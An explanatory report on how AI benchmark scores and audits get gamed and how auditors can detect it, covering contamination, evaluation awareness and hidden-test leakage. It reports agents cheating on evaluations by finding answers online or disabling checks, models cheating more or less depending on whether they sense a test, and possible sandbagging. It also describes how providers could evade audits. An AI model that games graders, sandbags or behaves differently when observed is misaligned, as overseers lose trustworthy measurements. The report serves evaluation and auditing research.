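Suppose a model is 10 points behind the leader on MMLU. To catch up, it has to gain a total of 570 points across the 57 subjects. If it scores 40% on each of its ten weakest subjects, it can gain up to 60 points on each, or 600 in total, so training on those ten can be enough to close the gap.

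Other scoring rules make this harder. One ranks models by median task score. Another, pairwise majority, requires the winner to match or beat each other model on at least half of the tasks. A third, mean win rate, takes the share of models that a model matches or beats on each task and averages it over all tasks. The table shows how many tasks the developer of a typical model would have to train on.

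| Scoring rule | MMLU (22 models) | BBH (4,507 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 16 of 57 (28%) | 13 of 24 (54%) |
| Median score | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Pairwise majority | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

Mean win rate is the hardest to game because a perfect score on a task counts no more than a score that narrowly beats the other models. Its drawback is that a model's result depends on which other models are on the list.

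Strong models need much less help. On MMLU, three of the 22 models (14%), including the one already in first place, could rank first on average score with five subjects or fewer. Gordienko and colleagues also prove that finding the minimal combination of tasks under mean win rate is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. This gives little protection in practice, since they solved the problem exactly for both benchmarks with standard software.

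Their assumptions favour the developer, because real training on leaked items may help only partly and may lower scores elsewhere. The benchmark's size also matters, which the percentages don't show. Training on 28% of a benchmark means training on 2,800 items if it has 10,000, and 28 items if it has 100.

### Four ways to learn the test

Contamination can happen by accident, when the text a provider collects from the web includes test items. A provider can also deliberately train on the items, on paraphrases of them, or on other items of the same kind.

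| Route | Does the ability improve? | What trace does it leave? |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental contamination | Usually little | The model may recite items, and may score higher on them than on new ones |
| Deliberate training on the items | Usually little | Often a large gap between published and new items |
| Training on paraphrases | Mostly just on this benchmark | No matching text, and scores also rise on new items from the same benchmark |
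| Training on the same kind of task | Yes, for that task | No gap between published and new items |

A provider may not notice accidental contamination. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that when training data overlap with a test, the training loss falls and the test score rises, as they would if the model were really improving. To tell the difference, the provider needs a check outside its usual measurements, such as a membership inference test or test items written after it collected the training data.

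*Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) reports a controlled experiment. The researchers trained small models from scratch on text that contained between 0 and 316 copies of the test set of MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics problems. They fitted curves to estimate the lowest loss on the test set that unlimited computing power could achieve. The estimate was 3.59 with no copies and 0.03 with 316 copies, which correspond to giving each correct token a probability of roughly 3% and 97%. When the researchers tested the contaminated models on two modified versions of the problems, the results strongly suggested that the models had memorised the text rather than learned to reason about mathematics.

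Adding more fresh training data weakened the effect, because the copied problems then made up a smaller share of the total. A single copy of the provider's 25,000-word file would be about 3 parts in a billion of a ten-trillion-token training set, so one accidental exposure might have little effect. But a file that short is easy to paste into articles, code repositories and discussion threads, and a popular set could appear in the training data many times.

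### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

The best-known recent case of contamination in leading models involves SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems. A model solves a problem if its changes to the code pass tests it can't see. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024 and had stopped reporting scores on it by February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for stopping.

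The first is faulty tests. OpenAI examined 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and OpenAI found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests require a detail, such as a function name, that the problem description may never mention, so they reject working fixes. In another 18.8%, the tests check for features that the description leaves out. Because OpenAI chose problems that models often failed, the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, but the flawed problems make up at least 16% of it.

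The second reason is contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests require a new parameter that the description does not clearly specify. The model's written reasoning included the parameter's name and the software version that introduced it. Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 points on a 500-problem benchmark, slightly more than the 6-point rise in the best published score over the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. Some of the 31 solutions may have been good guesses, but contamination could also have helped with easier problems.

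OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every problem. GPT-5 had the solutions and 15 turns per problem to draw out what each model had memorised, while another model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. Each of the three models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. Gemini did so for one problem when given only the problem's identification code.

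This is good evidence that the models had seen parts of the benchmark, but nobody can use it to correct their scores because OpenAI gives examples, not a count. An auditor could run a similar test on the provider's 100 prompts by showing the model half of each prompt and asking for the rest. If the model recites the rest, the prompt was probably in its training data, but a model that fails to recite a prompt may still have learned the answer.

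### Paraphrases and practice

Providers often look for contamination by searching their training data for text that matches the test items, but this search misses reworded questions. Shuo Yang and colleagues showed this in 2023 by training fairly small models on rephrased test questions. The models then scored about as well as much larger ones.

*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, 2026) uses the term "semantic duplicate" for an item that has the same content as a test item in different words. The training text of Olmo, an open language model, contains semantic duplicates of 76% of the test problems from CodeForces, a programming competition site, and of every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises.

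Spiesberger then fine-tuned models on semantic duplicates from a benchmark and tested them on held-out items from the same benchmark. Accuracy on those items rose by up to 22 points. When duplicates were as common as in real training data, it rose by 10 to 11 points, though the effect varied between benchmarks. Training on items that covered similar subjects but were not duplicates had no such effect. Most of the gain disappeared on other benchmarks that test similar abilities, so the models had mainly become better at that particular benchmark.

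At realistic rates, exact copies of test items also raised scores on held-out items, by about as much as the paraphrases or somewhat less. This is hard to reconcile with the MATH experiment, where the gains came from verbatim memory. The difference may be because the MATH models were tiny (two of the sizes tested had 34 million and 93 million weights) and learned from scratch, while fine-tuning starts with a model that can already do some of the task. The 0.4-point rise in the running example is therefore what pure memorisation would produce, but real training on the 100 prompts could raise the full benchmark score by more, even if the model gained little ability useful elsewhere.

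No published experiment appears to have trained a model on a compressed benchmark and then tested it on the remaining items. Compressed sets might behave differently from random ones, because a method that picks one item to represent each group of similar items may also pick unusually good training examples. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 119 papers on benchmark compression, and its list of open problems includes new models and outdated benchmarks but not gaming. It also recommends that makers of new benchmarks publish a compact version from the start instead of a large one. This would reduce the amount of testing needed, but an auditor who suspected gaming would have no larger benchmark to draw unseen items from.

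A provider can also avoid the published items and train on thousands of new ones of the same kind. Whether this counts as gaming depends on what the provider claims. The model that Dubiński and colleagues trained to count letters could do so afterwards, so a high score on 100 letter-counting questions would be accurate, but it would be misleading as evidence of general reasoning. *Line Goes Up?* (2025) compares this to practising part of an IQ test. People get better at that part, but their scores become less useful for predicting how they will do on other tasks.

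### Loopholes in the scoring

A model can also pass an item by exploiting a flaw in how the test works, without having learned the answer or gained the ability. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, describe how agents did this in tests run by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency NIST. Agents can run code and sometimes use the internet.

Agents can cheat on a test through solution contamination or grader gaming. In solution contamination, the agent finds the answer during the test, for example in an online walkthrough. This can happen even with items written after the model's training ended. In grader gaming, the agent satisfies the automatic scoring but not the purpose of the task, for example by switching off a check in the code instead of fixing the bug that made it fail.

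An AI tool searched CAISI's old test logs for cheating, and people checked each successful case it reported. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, agents had succeeded by finding answers online in 0.3% of logs. On SWE-bench Verified, 0.1% of logs showed successful solution contamination and 0.2% showed successful grader gaming. On an internal version of CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit known software flaws, 4.8% showed successful grader gaming. These figures are lower bounds and cover models released in 2025 or earlier. NIST's *Examples of cheating in CAISI’s agent evaluations* also reports that unsuccessful attempts were much more common than successes, and that several models found the same loopholes in particular CVE-Bench tasks. It cites tests by the company Scale AI in which models' performance fell by about 15% when they were blocked from a website that hosted many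 of the benchmarks.

Simple question-and-answer items can have loopholes too. If the provider's scoring rule accepts any answer that contains the correct option, a model can get every multiple-choice question right by listing all four options. New questions would not expose this, because the same rule would score them. To catch it, the auditor has to read the answers, which is manageable when there are 100.

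### How much are reported scores inflated?

There is also evidence that gaming has only a small effect on benchmark results overall. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined scores from many benchmarks into one estimate of each model's capability. They then made separate estimates from two groups of benchmarks published since 2024: nine that AI companies might have optimised for, and ten that they probably had not. The first group contained the benchmarks on which at least one of eight leading companies had publicly reported a score.

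On average, models seemed 0.12 units more capable on the first group of benchmarks. The best models improve by about 0.55 units a year, so the gap equals two to three months of progress. It may also be due to chance. When the researchers divided the benchmarks at random, they got a gap at least as large 22% of the time on average.

This counts against the view that companies' benchmark scores mostly don't reflect real ability. But reporting a score is only a rough sign that a company has optimised for a benchmark, and the method would miss some kinds of inflation. The method uses the same formula as item response theory, but treats each benchmark as a single item with its own difficulty. If contamination raised every model's score on a benchmark by a similar amount, the method would mostly treat the benchmark as easier and leave the capability estimates almost unchanged. It is better at detecting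 inflation that helps some models more than others.

The result is also consistent with the SWE-bench Verified audit, since one benchmark can be badly contaminated while the average effect across many is small. That average is weak evidence about any particular set of 100 published prompts, and such a set is much easier to game than most benchmarks.

### Comparing published and held-out items

An auditor can test for gaming by giving the model similar items that the provider has never seen. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI did this for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by writing a new set called GSM1k. Some model families did noticeably worse on the new problems, while the leading models showed little sign of a drop.

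Suppose the auditor has 100 held-out items to compare with the 100 published ones, and that both are random samples from the same pool. If the model has not gamed the test, the two scores should differ only by chance. The standard error of the difference is

√(2p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the model's average score over both sets and n is the number of items in each. For p = 0.6 and n = 100, this is 6.9 points. Only a higher score on the published items suggests gaming, so an auditor who accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm needs a gap of 1.645 × 6.9 = 11.4 points. In practice, this means at least 12 more right answers on the published items.

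The table shows how often this test would catch a model whose true score is 60%.

| Inflation on the published items | Chance of detection |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 18% |
| 10 points | 44% |
| 15 points | 73% |
| 20 points | 93% |
| 40 points | over 99.9% |

The model that memorised all 100 answers has almost no chance of passing. A provider that raises its score from 60% to 80% will probably fail too, but one that raises it only to 70% will pass more often than not.

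Adding held-out items is of limited help. Even with an unlimited supply, the score on the 100 published items would have a standard error of 4.9 points, so the auditor would need a gap of about 8 points between the published and held-out scores to show gaming. The set's small size therefore makes modest gaming hard to prove, as well as making the set easy to game. Held-out items are also difficult to reuse, because the provider can keep any that the auditor sends through its API.

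A gap can also appear without gaming if the published items are easier than the held-out ones. This is a real risk when the provider selected its prompts by a special method or when the auditor had to write new ones. The auditor can correct for it by running both sets on models that predate the set's publication. If the provider's model beats those models by 3 points on the held-out items and by 15 on the published ones, only the extra 12 points are suspicious. With 20 older models whose errors correlate at 0.5 with each other's and with the new model's, the standard error falls to about 5 points, and a gap of just over 8 points is enough. The correction works only if the difference in difficulty affects all the models about equally.

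Training on paraphrases is harder to catch because it also raises scores on held-out items. Suppose it raises a model's score from 60% to 80% on the published items and from 60% to 70% on the held-out ones. The gap is only 10 points, and the test has about an even chance of detecting it. Even if the test detects the gap, an auditor who trusts the held-out score will overestimate the model by 10 points. Spiesberger's results suggest that most of the gain should disappear on a different benchmark of the same ability, so the auditor can therefore add one. If the model does much worse there than other models that also score 70% on the held-out items, the auditor has reason to doubt both its published and held-out scores.

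## Can the audited party recognise the test and answer it differently?

Held-out items help against a model that has learned the published answers, but they help much less if the provider or model treats the auditor's queries differently from other users' queries. The provider may recognise the audit and change its responses. The model itself may also classify a prompt as a test and behave differently, without anyone at the company intending it.

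### A provider that recognises the audit

*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) studies a provider that gives the auditor different answers from the ones its users get. A web summary of the paper compares this to Dieselgate, in which software in cars detected an emissions test and reduced engine power to pass it. The paper cites two disputes over Meta. In one, researchers found inconsistencies in data the company had given them. In the other, critics found that Facebook's recommendation algorithm had behaved differently before and during a study. Neither dispute proves that Meta meant to mislead anyone.

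In the paper's setting, a model h gives yes-or-no answers about people, such as whether to approve a loan. The fairness rule is demographic parity, which requires two groups to get "yes" equally often:

μ(h) = P(h(X) = 1 | A = 1) − P(h(X) = 1 | A = 0)

X is a person's data and A is their group. The rule holds if μ is 0. The provider receives all the auditor's questions at once and knows who sent them, which is the worst case for the auditor.

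The auditor's defence is a prior, the paper's term for the set of models the auditor could reasonably expect for this task. It might contain every model that agrees with known outcomes at least 80% of the time. The auditor then checks whether the answers are fair and whether a model in the prior could have given them.

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that a provider that knows the auditor's prior can always pass. The prior must contain at least one fair model, because otherwise the auditor would know the provider was unfair without asking anything. The provider can therefore find a fair model in the prior and return that model's answers.

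Suppose a lender's model approves 30 of 50 applicants in one group and 20 of 50 in the other, and makes 15 mistakes across the 100. Each changed answer moves the 20-point gap by 2 points, so the lender has to change ten answers to close the gap. If it knows which applicants repaid their loans, it may be able to choose changes that correct the model's mistakes, and its answers will look both fair and unusually accurate. If it picks the ten at random, it will on average make 8.5 right answers wrong and correct 1.5 wrong ones. That raises the number of mistakes from 15 to about 22, and an auditor who tolerates only 20 will catch it.

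The auditor should therefore use labelled data that the provider has not seen, and check the accuracy of the answers as well as their fairness. How well this works depends on how unfair the true labels are (δ) and how much error the auditor tolerates (τ). If δ is 0, the check never catches cheating, because making the answers fairer doesn't move them further from the labels. If δ is as large as τ, the check always works. Between these extremes, the paper's calculation assumes that every model in the prior is equally likely. With many questions, almost all of those models have an error close to τ, so the calculation probably overstates how easy it is to catch an accurate provider cheating.

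The experiments were less encouraging than the theory. The researchers trained models to predict employment from US census data and to recognise features such as a smile in photographs of celebrities. The protected attribute was race for the census data and gender for the photographs. To imitate a cheating provider, they applied four standard methods for making models fairer, but only to the answers the auditor would see. This hid gaps of 10 to 20 points between groups, which in most cases was all of the model's unfairness.

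They then set the error limit at the error rate of the best model they had trained, and gave the auditor between 100 and 5,000 labelled examples. The unfairness a provider could hide shrank to zero for only one task, recognising smiles. That task is easy, so honest models make few mistakes and the auditor can set a tight limit. For the other tasks, a provider could still hide some unfairness however many examples the auditor had. A real auditor would probably have to set a looser limit, since this one would fail an honest provider whose model was slightly worse than the best.

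The accuracy check also works only when cheating makes the answers less accurate. If the provider in the running example gave auditors a better model than its customers get, the answers would become more accurate and pass the check. To detect this, the auditor would need to collect answers as an ordinary customer.

### Why flexible models are harder to audit

A provider can also answer honestly during the audit and change the model afterwards. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues assume in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) that the new model must still give the old answers to the audited questions, because the auditor could repeat them. They then calculate how far μ could differ between two models that agree on all those questions.

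For a type of model flexible enough to produce any pattern of answers, the largest difference is

2 − (s₁ + s₀)

where s₁ and s₀ are the fractions of each group that the auditor tested. The measure μ runs from −1 to 1, so no difference can exceed 2. An auditor who tests 1% of each group gets 1.98, and one who tests 10% gets 1.8, so the audit rules out very little. Choosing the questions cleverly doesn't help either. An answer about one person says nothing about anyone else, so a random sample with the same share of each group does just as well.

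Simple models are easier to audit because their answers constrain one another. Godinot and colleagues tested linear models, simple neural networks and two kinds of decision tree on three datasets, using 10% of each dataset as the audit set. They measured flexibility by how well a type of model can fit random labels. The more flexible the model, the more its fairness could change after the audit. The linear models' fairness could change very little on the two larger datasets. On the income data, the fairness of the most flexible trees could change by almost the full 2-point scale.

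Language models are far more flexible than any of these, but the study didn't test one. However, the result describes what a determined provider could hide, and Gao and colleagues found that ordinary changes to a language model often show up in unrelated answers too.

### Repeated audits

Regular audits should make a later change of model easier to catch. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring*, simulate 12 rounds of reporting, based on six years of half-yearly reports under the EU's Digital Services Act. In each round, a company reports a score m̂ and the number of cases n behind it. In some rounds the auditor finds out the true value m, and flags the report if

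|m̂ − m| > 1.96 √(m̂(1 − m̂)/n)

If the company reports a score of 50%, that score can be off by 3.1 points when it is based on 1,000 cases and by 9.8 points when it is based on 100. The table shows when the auditor catches a company that overstates its score by 5 points.

| What the company does | Audit every third round | Same, with a minimum of 500 cases | Audit every fourth round, then every round after a suspicious gap |
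|---|---|---|---|
| Overstates in every round | First audit | First audit | First audit |
| Overstates and reports on only 100 cases | Never | First audit | Never |
| Overstates only between scheduled audits | Never | Never | Never |

Small samples and unaudited rounds are separate problems, so increasing only the sample size or only the audit frequency leaves one of them unsolved. The minimum sample size also penalises companies that honestly have few cases. The company in the last row escapes because it knows the audit schedule. Burnat and Davidson expect that it could no longer be sure of escaping if the schedule were drawn in private, but they did not test this.

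With a set of 100 prompts, the auditor's sample is always small, so a provider that overstates its score by 5 points would usually pass.

### Models that recognise a test

Language models can often tell from a prompt that they are being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. In 2025, Needham and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 transcripts, half from tests and half from real use, and asked which were which. According to The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models also labelled too many transcripts as tests.

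Later studies mostly look at what a model writes in its reasoning or at its internal activations. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a simple classifier could separate test prompts from ordinary ones using the activations of all six models studied. This shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the models use it. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found that different measures hardly agree in open models, so percentages from different kinds of study can't be compared.

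Anthropic's latest figure, based on internal activations, is in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. The card reports that in 43% of automated audit transcripts, the model internally treated the situation as a test and this affected a choice it made, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the post that cites these numbers, objects that the company gives almost no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. A judge model assigned the scores, so the 43% also depends on how well it interpreted the activations.

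Outside evaluators have run into the same problem. Neo Research found that the Chinese models Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can tell when they are being evaluated (Constantin, 2026, *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*). Apollo Research could not fully complete its assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because the model's awareness of being evaluated made the results too hard to interpret, according to the LessWrong post *where we are on evaluation awareness*.

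### Does awareness change behaviour?

There is good evidence that a model can recognise a test and answer it differently, but not always in the direction people expect. The usual worry is that a model behaves better when it recognises a test. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* describes a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic suppressed the internal features linked to recognising fake scenarios. The model mentioned tests less often and in some cases misbehaved more, though it still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models. OpenAI and Apollo Research edited models' written reasoning. Covert rule-breaking became more common when they removed the suspicion of a test and rarer when they added it, according to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure*.

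*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) provides similar evidence from a small test of a newer model, using a task designed to tempt models into cheating. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. For Fable 5.1, the same sentence only reduced cheating from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work very tentative, and this comparison doesn't show whether the models would recognise a test without being told.

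In OpenAI research from November 2026, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how well six models respected warnings in a test and in similar cases from real use of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models wrote that they were being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

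A model's belief about the test's purpose seems to have mattered more than whether it recognised the test. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the input, perhaps because they took the warning itself for a trick. The test and real cases were only approximately matched, but *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) also argues that different beliefs about a test affect behaviour differently, so a single awareness rate can mislead.

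An auditor therefore can't correct a score by assuming that the model was on its best behaviour. Comparisons between models may be more reliable. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that scored better on the warnings test also tended to do better in real use.

Recognising the test probably matters less for ordinary exam questions, where a model can do little with that knowledge except try to answer correctly. The exception is sandbagging, where a model deliberately does worse than it could. In its 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic considers this possible in tests of dangerous capabilities, according to Kumari in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. Anthropic also says in the report that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

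### Published, fixed and synthetic

A provider can recognise its own 100 published prompts because it has the list. A model may recognise them if the file was in its training data. In Needham and colleagues' study, some models named the benchmark, such as MMLU, that a transcript came from.

A model can recognise synthetic prompts as a test even if it has never seen them before. OpenAI lists synthetic data among the cues that more capable models are getting better at spotting, along with obstacles that seem designed to test a particular behaviour. Prompts optimised for training could look even stranger, like the distilled images with impossible pixel values. OpenAI also warns that a test that seems realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next, so a fixed set gets easier to recognise over time.

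Cleaning up a prompt's format may not be enough to hide that it is a test. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, found that smaller models rely on format to recognise a test, while larger ones often reason about the prompt's content. All their models were small by current standards. The best results came from both cleaning up the prompts and adjusting the model's activations, but an auditor with black-box access can't adjust activations.

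Natural-looking prompts remove some of these cues. For this reason, OpenAI replays real conversations, stripped of identifying details, to different models. It has to simulate the tools the original model used, and inconsistencies in the simulation can reveal the test. A set of single questions and answers avoids that difficulty, but prompts taken from real users bring back the privacy risks. Natural prompts are also a poor way to find rare failures. An auditor checking whether a model will help with a crime has to ask for that help, and the request may look like a test however naturally it is worded.

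A provider can still recognise a naturally worded prompt if it is on a public list. Unpublished prompts in the style of ordinary users are harder for both the provider and the model to recognise. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* recommends rewriting test prompts to look like real use and varying their templates. An auditor can do this with the 100 published prompts and compare the two sets of answers. If the model refuses 95 of the published requests but only 70 of the rewritten ones, the published result does not reliably show how the model behaves in ordinary use. The auditor still won't know whether the provider treated the published prompts specially, the model recognised them, or the new wording alone changed the answers.

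## How can a test set be shared and still be trusted?

Keeping the prompts secret makes it harder for the provider to recognise the test, but it also stops outsiders from rerunning it, finding faulty questions and checking whether the auditor marked the answers fairly. Publishing all 100 prompts allows these checks but lets the provider train on every prompt that counts towards the score.

### Publishing the design but not the items

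In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues propose keeping a benchmark's content private and publishing its design. The content is the prompts, the expected answers and the scoring rules. The design is what the benchmark should measure and the evidence that it does.

One model for sharing a test set is the SAT, an American university entrance exam. The College Board, which runs it, keeps the current questions confidential but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. Hidden test items need more protection than exam questions, though, because exam candidates can remember only a few questions, whereas an auditor who tests a model through an API sends the provider the full text of every prompt.

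Existing AI benchmarks differ in how much they publish. Stanford's HELM publishes almost everything, including prompts and models' answers, which lets anyone check it but also lets developers train on it. NIST tests face recognition on secret images, which often stay secret afterwards, but publishes its protocols and error analyses. Scale AI keeps the datasets for its SEAL leaderboards private and excludes models that may have seen the prompts in an earlier test. But Scale also sells training data to AI developers, so outsiders have to trust a company with a stake in the results. Truong and colleagues propose also hiding the scoring rule, which makes loopholes harder to exploit but also harder for outsiders to find.

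Hidden items don't prevent selective reporting. On Chatbot Arena, where users write fresh prompts and vote between two anonymous answers, Meta reportedly tested 27 versions of Llama 4 and published only the strongest. Suppose a provider tests 27 versions on the same 100 hidden items, and every version has a true score of 60%, with errors that correlate at 0.5 between versions. The highest score will average about 67%. The auditor can prevent selective reporting by making the provider name one version before the test, or by publishing every result.

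### Why random draws can beat a fixed set

A fixed published set has a problem even if nobody memorises its items. A developer that knows which kinds of task count has a reason to train for those and neglect the rest. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Strategic Evaluation*, analyse this as a game between an evaluator and a developer. Each task f has a weight μ(f), which reflects how often people need it, and f(θ) is how well model θ does it. The model's value to society is

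u(θ) = Σ μ(f) f(θ)

The evaluator knows only some of the tasks that matter. It announces how it will choose and score tasks, the developer trains a model, and the evaluator runs the test. If the evaluator announces a fixed set, performance on tasks outside the set doesn't affect the developer's reward. Truong and colleagues prove that whenever a fixed set is incomplete, there are cases where the developer maximizes its reward by building a worse model than it could have.

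Random draws can change this. Suppose the evaluator keeps its list private and tests one task drawn from it at random. The developer now has to train for everything it thinks might be on the list. Let π(f) be the weight it expects each task to have. The regret, meaning the shortfall from the most valuable model possible, is then at most

4B × TV(μ, π), where TV(μ, π) = ½ Σ |μ(f) − π(f)|

B is the largest possible gap between two models' scores on a single task. TV is 0 if the developer's expectations match what people need and 1 if the two don't overlap. If people need English for half their tasks, and the developer expects English to make up 60% of the test, TV is 0.1 and the regret is at most 0.4B.

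Randomness is not enough by itself. A developer that correctly guesses that the list contains only English exam questions will still train only for those. The benefit comes from the developer's belief that the list might contain tasks that the evaluator doesn't in fact know about. (By contrast, a provider that knows exactly which models an auditor considers plausible can always pass a fairness audit, as Garcia Bourrée and colleagues proved.)

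### How repeated draws leak

Testing a single task gives a very noisy score, so the evaluator will want to draw more. If it shows the developer k tasks in each round, the developer gradually learns what is on the list. With F tasks in all, Truong and colleagues prove that the regret after t rounds is at most

4B × kt/(kt + F)

For k = 100 and F = 10,000, the bound is 0.04B after one round, 0.36B after ten and 1.01B after 34. The regret is a weighted average of gaps that are each at most B, so it can't exceed B, and from then on the bound gives no information about it. At one round a week, 34 rounds would take about eight months.

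The bound is a worst case, so it doesn't predict that the test will fail in round 34. It is also looser than it needs to be, since a standard inequality would replace 4B with 2B and keep the bound useful for almost 100 rounds. On the other hand, the proof generously assumes that the developer knows about all 10,000 tasks and starts with the right view of their importance.

Showing fewer tasks slows the leak but makes the scores less accurate, because the variance of a score is proportional to 1/k, where k is the number of tasks shown. The table uses the original bound and a model that scores 60%.

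| Tasks shown per round | Standard error of the score | Last round in which the bound is useful |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 9.8 points | 133 |
| 100 | 4.9 points | 33 |
| 400 | 2.4 points | 8 |

In each case, the bound covers only about the first 3,300 tasks the evaluator shows. The evaluator can choose how quickly to use them up, but can get more only by finding new tasks.

Truong and colleagues therefore add a correction step. Before each round, the evaluator finds a gap in the test's coverage (from users' complaints, for example) and shifts part of the test towards it. If the evaluator shifts 10% of the test each round, what the developer learned earlier goes out of date. At 100 tasks per round, the developer never has the equivalent of more than 1,000 current observations, and the bound levels off at 0.36B. But finding and adding new tasks is slow. HELM added only about 20 benchmarks in five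 years.

They also derive a formula for the best number of tasks per round. With 10,000 tasks and a 10% correction, it gives about 16, which would make the standard error 12 points. The formula adds the variance of the score, a squared quantity, to a measure of regret, so the balance between them is arbitrary. An auditor who has to check a claim of 80% should instead choose the number of tasks based on how accurate the score must be.

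To illustrate the theory, Truong and colleagues fitted a statistical model with eight skills to the results of 48 AI models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They then simulated a developer that divides a fixed budget among those skills. The pool had 400 tasks, but the evaluator knew only the 90 that required only skills from a set of four.

When the evaluator published a fixed set, the developer's model stayed well below the best possible one, and publishing more of the 90 tasks didn't help. When the evaluator drew tasks at random, a developer that knew about all eight skills and had enough practice tasks of its own came close to the best possible model. In a second simulation of 200 rounds, regret kept growing when the evaluator made no corrections, and grew faster when the evaluator showed more tasks per round. With a 10% or 20% correction, regret rose at first and then fell.

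The experiment is weak evidence about how AI companies would respond, because the researchers trained no real models and the simulated developer follows the same assumptions as the theory. The theory also complicates the advice to publish a benchmark's design, since a developer that reads a complete list of the tested abilities knows which others it can neglect.

### What scores give away

A provider can learn about hidden answers from scores alone. Suppose a test has 100 yes-or-no items and the auditor reports the exact score each time. The provider submits a set of answers, changes one answer, and submits again. If the score goes up, the new answer is right; if it goes down, the old one was. By repeating this for each item, the provider can work out every answer from about 100 scores.

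Competition organisers have long had this problem, and the main defences date from 2015. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) proposed a "reusable holdout", which compares a model's average on public training data with its average on hidden data. If the two are close, the analyst learns only that they agree. If they differ, the analyst gets a figure with random noise added, and the method stops after too many disagreements. The noise, a technique from differential privacy, protects the hidden items. As long as disagreements are rare enough, the number of questions an analyst can safely ask grows exponentially with the size of the hidden set. An auditor could apply the same idea by reporting only that the scores on published and held-out items agree, unless the gap between them is suspicious.

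*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) introduces a simpler rule for leaderboards. A participant sees a new score only if it beats their previous best by a set margin, and the organiser rounds it to a multiple of that margin. With a margin of 5 points and a previous best of 70%, a submission that scores 74% still shows as 70%, and one that scores 76% shows as 75%. This hides small lucky gains, so the participant can't build on them.

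The competition site Kaggle relied mainly on limiting how often people could resubmit, and partly on rounding scores. Blum and Hardt show that the worst-case error of Kaggle's method grows with the square root of the number of submissions, so it is ten times larger after 1,000 submissions than after 10. The Ladder's error grows at most as the cube root of the logarithm of the number of submissions, which is a 44% increase over the same range. In a simulated attack, Kaggle's scores quickly became unreliable, while the Ladder's showed only a small bias. On submissions from a real Kaggle competition, the two methods gave very similar leaderboards, but that competition had little overfitting to prevent.

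The simplest version of the Ladder assumes that each participant has only one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of hidden items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A provider that submits through subsidiaries would weaken the protection in the same way.

*AuditLock* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) measures how many scores an attacker needs. It studies statistical offices that use protected records to check synthetic data tables before releasing them. The attacker knows which records are in the audit but not their labels, chooses what to submit, and sees the exact average. The calculation is the same for a test with yes-or-no answers, although the study doesn't involve a language model.

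With 400 records, a simple method recovered 64% of the labels after 40 scores, 84% after 200, and all of them in every run after 400, where guessing would give 50%. A better method, which uses each label's limited range, needed only 240 scores to recover them all. Opoku and Banahene recommend treating an audit as used up once the number of exact scores reaches about half the number of items, which is 50 scores for 100 hidden items.

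Rounding the reported scores can help prevent an attacker from using them to recover the answers, but only if the rounding is coarse. Experiments on sets of 200 to 800 items, scaled to a 100-item test, suggest that rounding percentage scores to half a point gives no protection and rounding to 1.5 points only delays the attack. The equivalent of rounding to 5 points prevented full recovery in at least 19 of 20 runs, even when the attacker had more scores than there were items. Rounding this coarsely adds little error for an auditor, because a score on 100 items already has a standard error of 4.9 points, and rounding to the nearest 5 raises it to about 5.1. However, an attacker that fails to recover every answer may still recover many of them.

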